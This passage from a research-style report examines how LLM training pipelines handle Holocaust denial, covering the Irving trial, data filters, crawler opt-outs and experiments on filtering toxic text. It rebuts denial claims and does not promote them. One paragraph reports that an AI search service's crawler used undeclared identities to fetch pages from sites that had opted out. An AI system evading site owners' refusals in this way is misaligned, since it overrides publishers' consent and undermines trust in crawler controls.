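That telex is document 3051-PS. Irving told the court that he had been summarising a different message, 3052-PS, sent at about the same time. Lipstadt's lawyers obtained that message overnight, and Irving then accepted that it could not have been his source. He said he had made an innocent mistake. The judge, Charles Gray, found that Heydrich had authorised the destruction to continue with narrow exceptions, so Irving had told his readers nearly the opposite of what happened.

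This passage is technically distortion rather than denial, because it admits the pogrom but misstates what the Nazi leaders did about it. Denial texts use the same technique. The citation is correctly formatted, the archive exists, and a reader would need both documents and some German to discover the problem.

The historian Richard Evans spent a very long time checking Irving's work, and needed 740 pages to trace Irving's use of sources in *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*. History News Network's *Richard Evans* describes how he compared Irving's writing with the originals cited in its footnotes. Gray considered nineteen examples, upheld nearly all of the criticisms, and concluded that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence".

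Gray also praised Irving's military history for its thorough archival research, mastery of detail and clear, vivid style. Developers want quality filters to select writing with roughly these qualities.

### What the filters measure

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers remove harmful text before training. Many developers disclose very little. For example, the survey found no mention of such a filter in the reports on Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though those companies may still have used one. The disclosed methods fall into a few types.

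The simplest filter is a word blocklist, which removes any page or sentence that contains a listed word. When Google built C4, it used a public list of obscene words and dropped any page that contained one. This method matches words regardless of who is speaking. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that common matches included "sex" and "nude" for this list, and "slave" for a list of hateful terms. The word "slave" appears in any decent account of forced labour under the Nazis.

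Domain blocklists filter pages by web address. The developers of the Falcon models compiled theirs semi-automatically. Such lists mostly cover pornography, fraud and malware, but developers could add denial publishers to them. This would remove the publishers' articles, however politely written, but miss any copies posted on unlisted domains.

Toxicity classifiers score each piece of text by how closely it resembles examples that people have labelled abusive. The developer picks a threshold, often a probability of 0.8, and removes any text that scores higher. The score measures hostile language, with some allowance for context.

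Filters based on similarity to Wikipedia try to measure quality. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, with books and popular web pages as further examples of good text. Stranisci and Hardmeier built a simple version, which works roughly like this:

1. They collected 50,000 Wikipedia articles as good examples and 50,000 random web pages as bad ones.
2. A program assigned every word to one of 1,000 numbered slots and counted how many words from each page fell into each slot. A page thus became a list of 1,000 counts, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀.
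3. Training found a weight for each slot, positive if its words were more typical of Wikipedia and negative if they were more typical of the random pages.
4. A new page's score is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀, where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Pages below a threshold are out.

Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, but it changes only one word count by one. A filter based on word counts can learn that words like "archive", "document" and "1943" are typical of an encyclopedia, but it can't determine whether a cited document exists.

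A second version took its good examples from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Upvotes measure popularity among Reddit users as much as quality, and upvotes from three members of a neo-Nazi forum would be enough to qualify a page.

More recent filters select for educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, the company Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B score about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching, with a focus on school-level material. It then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. A looser edition, FineWeb-Edu-score-2, includes pages that scored at least 2.

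Llama may well have scored a denial article lower for being false, even though its instructions concerned educational value rather than accuracy. The small classifier could learn to do this only from examples. If one web page in 10 million comes from a denial source (the hypothetical rate used earlier for Dolma), a sample of 450,000 pages has about a 96% chance of containing none.

DataComp-LM (DCLM), a corpus from a large group of universities and companies, uses a classifier trained to distinguish good text from ordinary web pages. The examples of good text were answers to instructions, mostly written by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The developers kept the top-scoring tenth of pages. This filter favors helpful explanations, so a denial encyclopedia with short, clear entries might score higher than a denial journal.

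None of these filters checks whether a claim is true.

### Two invented pages

Consider two web pages, both made up for this example.

The first is an article, "Air-Raid Protection at Crematorium 2", with sixty footnotes and a table of room dimensions. It claims that a basement at Auschwitz-Birkenau was a bomb shelter, not a gas chamber, and quotes a genuine letter of March 1943 in which the camp's builders ordered a gas-tight door. Irving made this argument in court, and Gray rejected it. The plans contain no reference to a shelter. The room would have held only a fraction of the prisoners, and it was about a mile and a half from the SS barracks. Witness accounts of the gassings agree with one another and with the construction documents.

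The second page is a transcript of a survivor's testimony on the website of a small memorial society. She repeats the slur a guard shouted at her mother. She describes a beating and says the women had to stand nude in the snow. She speaks in short, broken sentences and sometimes corrects herself.

| Filter | Denial article | Survivor's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | Passes, since it contains no slurs or obscenities | Fails on "nude", and on the slur if it is listed |
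| Domain blocklist | Fails if somebody has listed the site; a copy on an ordinary blog passes | Passes |
| Toxicity classifier | Passes | May lose the sentences with the slur and the beating, or the whole page |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | Probably scores well, with its dates, place names and third-person prose | Probably scores lower, because it is speech |
| FineWeb-Edu | Uncertain: it resembles teaching material but is very specialised | Uncertain: a history teacher might use it, but it explains little |
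| DCLM | Middling, as it is dense and full of references | Probably low, as it answers no question and explains nothing |

No developer is known to use all six filters, so whether each page is kept depends on the corpus. A developer who used C4's word list and a Wikipedia filter would probably keep the denial article and lose the testimony. With FineWeb-Edu, the result is uncertain. Only the domain blocklist can be expected to remove the article, and it filters by domain without checking the text.

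### What tests of filters have found

The tests described here measured abuse, vaccine misinformation and broad categories of harm. None of their published results covers a set of denial texts, so the claim that footnoted denial gets through filters rests on analogy. The analogy is fairly good for quality filters and weaker for classifiers that detect conspiracy theories.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They looked only at passages that mentioned a person with an entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Their Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but kept 90.5% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69.3% of the flagged ones.

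Harmful sentences survived filtering more often than ordinary ones. Their share of the text was about 6% larger after the Wikipedia filter than before it, and about 26% larger after the OpenWebText filter. One reason for caution is that "harmful" here means flagged by one of five crude detectors, which often disagreed. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. Still, the result fits Luccioni and Viviano's finding that scoring pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia did little to separate hate speech from other text.

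If a quality filter lets through openly abusive sentences, it seems unlikely to stop polite ones.

Filters for educational value have been tested less systematically. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index for training data that the Swiss national AI project was using, including a version of FineWeb-Edu-score-2. They searched three of its 95 parts, picked at random, for phrases from a list of misinformation that ChatGPT had generated. One phrase was "vaccines cause autism", a claim that large studies have refuted.

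They print nine of the top hits. Judging by the extracts, five rebut the claim, two report on court cases about it and two promote it. One of the last two is titled "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism" and purports to present data from peer-reviewed medical papers. This is the nearest published parallel to a footnoted denial article, because it is a false claim with references in data that a classifier had selected for its educational value.

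The hits show that such pages get into the dataset, but not how common they are, because a search engine puts the closest matches first. These pages might also have failed the stricter threshold of the standard FineWeb-Edu. Another of the nine was an Associated Press news report from Infowars, a notorious conspiracy site, and blocking the domain would have removed it.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages into three groups for each of five kinds of harm. "Toxic" pages promote the harm, "topical" pages discuss it (as a news report or an academic study would), and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. GPT-4o classified a million pages from each of three corpora, using a long prompt that explained these distinctions.

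| Corpus | Toxic, any harm | Topical, any harm | Toxic, ideological harm | Topical, ideological harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

"Ideological harm" covers conspiracy theories, health misinformation, pseudoscience and political radicalisation. Denial would fall under this heading or under "hate and violence", though Mendu and colleagues do not report it separately.

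Toxic sexual content falls from 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, so the filters behind those two corpora do work on pornography. But toxic ideological content is two to three times as common in the filtered corpora as in Common Crawl, probably because filtering removes shopping sites and other pages with little prose, which leaves a higher proportion of articles. The comparison is only suggestive, since the three samples are not the same pages before and after filtering, but it fits what one would expect if the filters select pages mainly by their writing.

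Mendu and colleagues had two specialists label 491 pages by hand and compared GPT-4o's labels with theirs. For ideological harm, 80% of the pages that GPT-4o labeled toxic were toxic (its precision), but it found only 57% of the toxic pages (its recall).

They then used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier small enough to run on a large corpus. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a respectable 0.85. It did very well on sexual content (0.91) but poorly on the two categories where denial might belong, ideological harm (0.61) and hate and violence (0.51, its lowest score). The scores also measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with human experts, so they don't count mistakes that HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o.

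One of their examples resembles footnoted denial. GPT-4o read a passage stating that a named doctor had published findings in 1987 that microwave ovens damage DNA and can lead to cancer. It labelled the passage topical, as though it were neutral discussion, although microwaves don't carry enough energy to break DNA. It labelled a more alarmed passage about vaccines toxic, though that passage also cited a study. Two examples prove little, but a calm attribution to a named expert was evidently enough for one false claim to avoid the toxic label.

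### Could a better classifier catch it?

One could object that these tools are weak and that a developer could simply ask a strong model whether a page denies an atrocity. This objection has considerable merit. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would very probably do better on the same 491 pages. Denial is also unusually easy to detect with a filter designed for it, since deniers have added few new arguments since the 1970s. A model could recognize that an article concludes there were no gas chambers at Auschwitz without checking sixty footnotes.

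The cost of having a model read every page is not prohibitive either. Web pages supplied about 4.5 trillion tokens of the final training mix for Olmo 3. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, a model could read all of them for around $450,000, and a developer could save most of that by first selecting pages about history. However, very cheap models may not be good enough. When Mendu and colleagues gave their prompt to smaller open models, one found 23% of the toxic pages and another 3%, though they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, not for these models.

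A true fact check, which follows each citation to its source, would be far harder. It would be needed to catch distortion, because the conclusion is harder to recognize than that of outright denial. If a million pages about the Nazi period had 20 citations each, a model would have to find and read the sources for 20 million citations. Many of these sources are papers that no archive has put online, and some are handwritten. Irving once claimed that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had ordered that Jews were "to stay where they are". Himmler's handwritten telephone log recorded that administrative leaders of the SS had to stay, and Irving admitted that he had misread the German word *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews").

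The more serious difficulty is that a denial classifier could also remove rebuttals of denial, which have to quote it. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported someone else's hateful statements.

Gray's judgment is an extreme case, because his findings come hundreds of paragraphs after the arguments. Long passages headed "Irving's response" come in between, and in them Gray summarises Irving's case without comment. A classifier that reads only part of a document could easily see just one of these passages. HarmFormer reads at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, they cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and gave the whole page the score of its most toxic piece. A denial classifier that worked this way would almost certainly filter out the judgment.

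Even an accurate classifier would wrongly remove many reliable pages, because denial pages are so rare. Suppose a corpus has 500 denial pages and 5 million reliable pages about the Nazi period, and a classifier catches 95% of the denial pages but wrongly flags 1% of the reliable ones. It would remove 475 denial pages and 50,000 reliable ones, or about 105 reliable pages for each denial page. Those 50,000 would include a disproportionate number of rebuttals, trial records and studies of antisemitism, which are the pages a model most needs to answer a denier. Training experiments would be needed to determine whether removing the denial pages improves a model at all.

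A developer could also label suspect pages instead of deleting them. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that Meta did something similar for Llama 3 when it detected toxic text, left it in the data and used the labels at a later stage. People could then review the pages the classifier flagged. At two minutes a page, the 50,475 pages in the example would take one historian about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

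## Measurements of crawler opt-outs and paywalls: is reputable history becoming harder to collect?

Filters can only select from pages that crawlers have already collected, and many reputable publishers now tell crawlers not to collect theirs. Deniers want readers, so they have a strong incentive to make their material free. If newspapers, journals and archives restrict access while denial sites stay open, denial will make up a growing share of the text that developers can collect, even if no new denial material is written.

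Researchers have tested this idea fairly well for news but hardly at all for history.

### What "Consent in Crisis" measured

Most sites that opt out do so through robots.txt, a file that crawlers are not required to obey. The site owner can name particular crawlers in it, such as GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

The best-known study of these files is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. It examined about 14,000 web domains behind the corpora C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb (another filtered version of Common Crawl). Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used the Internet Archive's old copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service to trace changes month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

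The share of the corpora's tokens that came from domains completely blocking at least one of the crawlers in the study rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. Publishers reacted quickly after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023.

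The headline figures are higher than any one developer's loss, because a domain counted as restricted if it blocked even one crawler on the list. Among C4's largest domains, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, and those that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%. A developer who relied on Common Crawl would therefore have lost about half as much as OpenAI lost from its own crawling.

Longpre and colleagues also found that 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling or AI use, but most crawlers ignore terms of service. Paywalls appeared on 24.6% of the 2,000 biggest domains and 1.6% of the random sample. They did not rate sites for reliability, so their results can't show whether the remaining text was less reliable.

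### Reliable and unreliable news sites

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared how often reputable sites and misinformation sites disallow AI crawlers. It used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news sites by hand, to select 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%. For Common Crawl's crawler alone, the May 2025 figures were 48.3% and 3.1%.

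A second test in the same study complicates this apparently strong support for the hypothesis. Some sites block crawlers regardless of what their robots.txt files allow. The researchers requested each homepage with a program that identified itself as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked it. When the program used a different Anthropic crawler name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites may be less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, perhaps because hosting and security companies block bots on their behalf.

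Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar pattern in robots.txt files from 3,668 news outlets. The files disallowed GPTBot at 55.4% of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that highly factual outlets' share of tokens in the training dataset FineWeb, already small, fell from 0.46% in its first 2020 release to 0.26% in a 2025 release. This is the closest to direct evidence that reputable text is becoming scarcer in training data. However, publishers only began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in the last two of those five years, and the researchers do not claim that blocking caused the fall.

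Over a longer period, the share of FineWeb text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated good enough to include rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This is only mildly reassuring, because the classifier does not check facts.

### Most ordinary sites do not opt out

News sites opt out unusually often. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports a crawl of 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Much of the local history of the Holocaust took place in these countries, but Lawenda did not separate history sites from other sites.

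Many of the opt-outs were platform defaults rather than decisions by site owners. The e-commerce platform Shoptet produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs by adding a line against AI training to its customers' robots.txt files by default. A small memorial society's site is therefore probably open to crawlers, and if it isn't, the society may not know. A similar default could also close a denial site to crawlers.

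Popular sites behaved more like newspapers: of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out.

Lawenda also found that studies relying on Common Crawl undercount opt-outs. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those that Common Crawl had recorded. Sites that block Common Crawl's robot rarely appear in its archive, so a list taken from the archive misses many of the sites that have opted out.

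### Museums, journals and denial sites

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of crawler rules at Holocaust memorial museums, history journals or denial sites. The nearest figures are for museums and academic journals in general.

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 100 museum sites. Of these, 11% block Common Crawl's crawler by name and 9% block GPTBot. Museums are about average, since 13% name an AI crawler in robots.txt and 12.7% of 11,100 popular landing pages disallow at least one. They are far more open than newspapers. But 32% of the museum sites use CAPTCHAs, compared with 22% of all sites. Zyte sells web-scraping services and so has a commercial interest in such barriers, though anyone can check a robots.txt file.

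Museums that want their history to be widely read sometimes turn crawlers away to keep their sites online. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports a survey of 43 libraries, museums, archives and similar organisations for the GLAM-E Lab, a project that helps cultural institutions open their collections. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 blamed bots gathering AI training data. Some online collections had crashed. Robots.txt did little to help, so institutions set up firewalls that screen visitors by address, country or declared identity. They were reluctant to require logins, partly because they want the public to see their collections. Institutions with bot trouble were more likely to answer the survey, so 39 out of 43 is not a typical rate.

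Academic journals look much more closed to AI bots. MediaPost's *Swatting The Bots* reports that the security company ImmuniWeb found that 74% of top academic journals and 73% of leading research databases block them. The figures are not specific to history.

An experiment in meteorology gives some idea of how paywalls affect a search. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find articles mentioning the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. They already had a list of 102 such articles from a published review. Without a library login, OpenAI's Codex found 42 of them and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15. After a researcher logged in through a university library, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79.

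Free articles could be inaccessible too. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and the tool found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Some older articles in another journal were online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot match.

Much of the specialist literature on the Holocaust is in subscription journals and old print volumes. A chatbot without a library login would probably miss a good deal of it, but would not face these obstacles with a denial journal that posts plain text for free.

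A direct study of history sites would take a few days. Someone could list 100 memorial museums, 100 history journals and the denial publishers that the SPLC names, download their robots.txt files, and request a page from each site using each major crawler's user-agent name.

### How much the balance could move

Suppose a crawler can reach 1,000 pages about the Holocaust, and one of them is denial. If 30% of the 999 reputable pages become unavailable, about 699 remain, and the share of denial rises from 0.10% to 0.14%. That increase seems very unlikely to change a model's behavior.

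The outcome can be very different for a small camp that few people have written about. If there are three reputable pages and two denial pages, denial pages make up 40% of the total. If two of the reputable pages then become unavailable to crawlers, that share rises to about 67%.

How likely this is depends on who published the reputable pages. Assume that they are on three separate sites, that each site decides independently, and that both denial pages stay. If the three sites block Common Crawl as often as reputable news sites do (48%), the chance that at least two of them block it is:

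3 × 0.48² × 0.52 + 0.48³ ≈ 0.47

By the same calculation, at the museum rate of 11%, denial would end up in the majority about 3% of the time if the reliable pages were all on museum sites, compared with nearly half the time if they were all in newspapers.

These rates are for sites in general, and the three pages about a real camp might well be on the same website. But the calculation suggests that withdrawals matter mainly in data voids, where reliable pages are already scarce, and that an open museum page is very valuable there.

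### Blocking training without blocking search

OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search. According to FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, OpenAI tells publishers to block GPTBot on pages they want to keep out of training, but not to block OAI-SearchBot if they want to appear in ChatGPT's summaries. Three samples show that many publishers treat the two crawlers differently.

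| Sample | Block GPTBot (training) | Block OAI-SearchBot (search) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 large publishers, July 2026 (FT Strategies) | 56% | 23% |
| 504 publishers, 2026 (IPTC) | 38% | 20% |
| 100 museum sites, 2026 (Zyte) | 9% | 3% |

The middle row comes from *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. About half of the publishers it covers block no AI crawlers. FT Strategies chose its 70 publishers partly because they were involved in public discussions of AI licensing, so its higher figures are not surprising.

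A museum that blocks only GPTBot can still appear as a source in ChatGPT's answers. If it also blocks OAI-SearchBot, its pages should stop appearing there, leaving denial pages on the same subject with one less page to compete against. Blocking affects search answers much sooner than it affects training, because a search depends on the pages it can retrieve at that moment.

Google's controls are less flexible. FT Strategies notes that the name Google-Extended covers both training future Gemini models and using pages to support Gemini's answers, so a museum cannot refuse one without refusing the other. Refusing both does not affect its place in ordinary Google results. A curator who blocks every AI crawler on a list copied from the internet could easily remove the museum from chatbot answers while trying only to keep it out of training data.

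### Did search tools obey opt-outs?

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

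The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. They also sometimes identified articles they should not have been able to read. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked its crawler. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had blocked its crawler and put the articles behind a paywall.

This suggests that Perplexity ignored some opt-outs but doesn't prove it, because a tool could have found the text elsewhere. For example, USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and the products have changed a lot since then.

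Other evidence on compliance is mixed. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new system of web permissions, describes an August 2025 report by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare found that Perplexity had used undeclared identities and changed networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its crawler. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies, led by Enze Liu and Taein Kim, in which the declared crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected robots.txt.

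Crawlers' disregard for opt-outs is bad for publishers, but it weakens the case that reputable text is becoming harder to collect. Allowing crawlers doesn't guarantee accurate citations. In the Tow Center's test, 10 of the 20 publishers allowed Google's AI crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

### Why reputable history may still be there

Wikipedia publishes its text under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and its articles on the Holocaust are long and heavily sourced. Most museum sites in Zyte's sample do not block AI crawlers. Makhortykh, who wrote UNESCO's 2024 paper, argues in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that more high-quality information about genocides is available than ever before, because institutions have digitised old material and produced new work for the web. He worries whether people will find it among the misleading content. On this view, the pages lost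 to opt-outs and paywalls have to be weighed against those that museums add.

Developers can also pay for text they are not allowed to crawl. FT Strategies counted 30 publicly known agreements between publishers and AI or AI-search companies. The Associated Press blocks GPTBot but has a partnership with OpenAI, and El País blocks Perplexity's crawler although its owner has a deal with Perplexity. In such cases the developer may receive articles through a private feed, so a block in robots.txt does not always mean that the developer lacks the publisher's text. Developers also license some books, which matter more than news for history. They are unlikely to license text from denial publishers, so licensing should shift the balance towards reputable text, at least for companies that can afford it.

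Old crawls are another large source of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. That text is still in the dataset. Old crawls would be a poor substitute for current news, but an accurate article about 1942 does not go out of date quickly. A model that relied on them would miss newer work, such as documents from recently opened archives or a historian's reply to a new denial book.

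Common Crawl may not remove all of a publisher's old pages, even when the publisher asks. In November 2025 The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's investigation of the archive. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Reisner found millions of paywalled articles in it. Many paywalls send the whole article to the browser and then hide it with a script, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

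In July 2023, The New York Times had asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, but Reisner found many of them still in the archive. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, a Times spokesman then said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the newspaper's content. Common Crawl says it has made the changes publishers asked for as far as technically possible. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, called several of The Atlantic's claims false and misleading, including the accusation that his organisation had lied to publishers.

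Reisner also found that Common Crawl's public search tool wrongly showed "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains. An auditor who relied on that tool could mistakenly conclude that a newspaper's reporting on a massacre had been removed from the archive.

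## Training experiments: does removing denial weaken a model's ability to rebut it?

Even if a developer could find every denial page in a training corpus, it isn't obvious whether to delete them all or keep them, perhaps with a label. Models learn by predicting text, so a model trained on denial may go on to generate it. But a model trained without any denial claims may fail to recognise one or be unable to rebut it.

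Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training two models on data that differs only in its denial text and comparing their answers. The closest experiments added or removed hateful language, harmful instructions, biology or invented facts, so any conclusions about denial have to be inferred from those results.

### What a rebuttal requires

Consider a user who writes "funny how 271k turned into six million". The comment contains no slur and doesn't mention Jews or Germany. A model needs three separate abilities to answer it well:

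- It has to recognise the claim. "271k" is deniers' shorthand for a figure of about 271,000, which they present as a Red Cross count of everyone who died in the Holocaust.
- It has to know the documentary answer. The figure is a tally of death certificates that a registry office in Arolsen, Germany, had issued for individual camp prisoners. The Nazis shot or gassed most of their victims without registering the deaths at all.
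- It has to decline to endorse the claim, even if the user argues back or asks it to treat the death toll as an open question.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might be able to describe the Arolsen certificates but fail to recognise the code. Or it might recognise the code but be unable to explain what is wrong with the number, in which case it is unlikely to persuade a teenager who half believes the number.

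The abilities probably also come from different text. The code appears on forums and in watchdogs' guides to antisemitic slang, while the explanation comes from archives and fact-checkers. Much of a chatbot's willingness to contradict a user comes from its later training as an assistant. Deleting denial pages could therefore damage a model's ability to recognize the code without affecting the other two abilities.

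### Recognising a claim

The evidence favours keeping bad text in training data if a model is to recognise such text. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. One set of filters used Google's Perspective classifier to remove toxic pages, and the strictest of these removed 39% of C4.

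Longpre and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, meaning they trained it further, on the same smaller dataset of labelled examples of offensive text. The models first trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The best at identifying it were the models first trained on data with the *least* toxic pages removed. Fine-tuning on the detection task didn't fully make up for what the filter had removed.

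Removing toxic text may weaken a model's ability to detect it only slightly. Books had the most toxic language of any source in the Pile, and removing all of them lowered detection scores by 1.3% and toxic output by 6.2%. A developer who cared mainly about output might accept that tradeoff.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up from 0% to 25% of the mix, in steps of five percentage points. The posts came from the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, where Holocaust denial is common, so the models trained on them probably saw a good deal of it. Li and colleagues did not count it or test for it.

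Detection of hateful statements improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose. The test set, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Many of the hateful ones contain no slurs, so ToxiGen is a reasonable stand-in for coded denial and a better one than a test for swearing.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so concepts have to share. They give each concept *i* a direction vᵢ of length 1 and define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

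Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*

An entanglement score of 0 means a developer could adjust the concept without disturbing any other, while a score of 1 means the concept is indistinguishable from another. In toy networks that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the gap closed as the researchers supplied more examples. If denial works the same way, a model that has seen very little of it may represent it almost as it represents ordinary Holocaust history, and training the model to avoid denial could damage its knowledge of that history.

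The effect was modest in the real models. Simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 4chan made up 25% of the training data than when the data included none.

A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues' smallest addition was 5% of the training text. That is 500,000 times the share denial sources would have if they supplied one page in 10 million, the hypothetical rate used earlier for Dolma. It is also 100 times the share of all extremist and hateful text in Dolma, which is about 1 document in 2,000. Keeping or deleting denial in its natural quantity may therefore make no measurable difference to general detection.

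Recognising "271k" is more like knowing a fact than recognising a tone of voice. A model either has or hasn't learned what the number refers to, and it may have learned this from very few pages.

### Knowing the documentary answer

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that could not help anyone make a biological weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with the relevant biology filtered out and one with no filtering.

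The stronger filter was a crude one that dropped any document containing at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to rate each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the others. Their scores on other subjects did not appear to decline.

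The effect of filtering also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted relearning it much better than models that had been made safe after training.

This result shows that a developer could probably make a model ignorant of deniers' specific claims. But a list of key terms taken from denial books would include "crematorium", "Zyklon" and "Auschwitz", and a filter that dropped every page with two of them would remove most museum pages on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues could accept over-filtering because they wanted the model to be ignorant, but a developer who wants it to explain the Arolsen certificates can't.

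They also tried a less strict filter, which sent flagged documents from the final phase of training to a second classifier that let nearly half of them back in. A two-stage filter would also help with denial, but only if the second stage could distinguish denial from rebuttal. Mendu and colleagues' classifier mostly raised false alarms on pages that reported someone else's statements.

A newer result casts some doubt on how durable filtering is. In an experiment with medical text, *DETER* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. At the largest scale tested, about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book, were enough.

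The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested models on factual questions. But a denial book consists largely of stock arguments in a particular style, so fine-tuning an openly available model on a single such book might well restore most of what a filter had removed.

Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using text it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with no denial in its training data could still repeat denial from a web search result, and it would have less practice recognizing denial.

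### Declining to endorse a claim

The clearest evidence for deletion comes from what models write unprompted. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that filtering toxic pages out of C4 made a model's output less toxic, and that stricter filters tended to reduce toxicity further. Longpre and colleagues found the same.

Both studies tested models without the later training that turns them into assistants. Li and colleagues also applied several treatments meant to reduce toxicity. The table shows the toxicity of their models' output on ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

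| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
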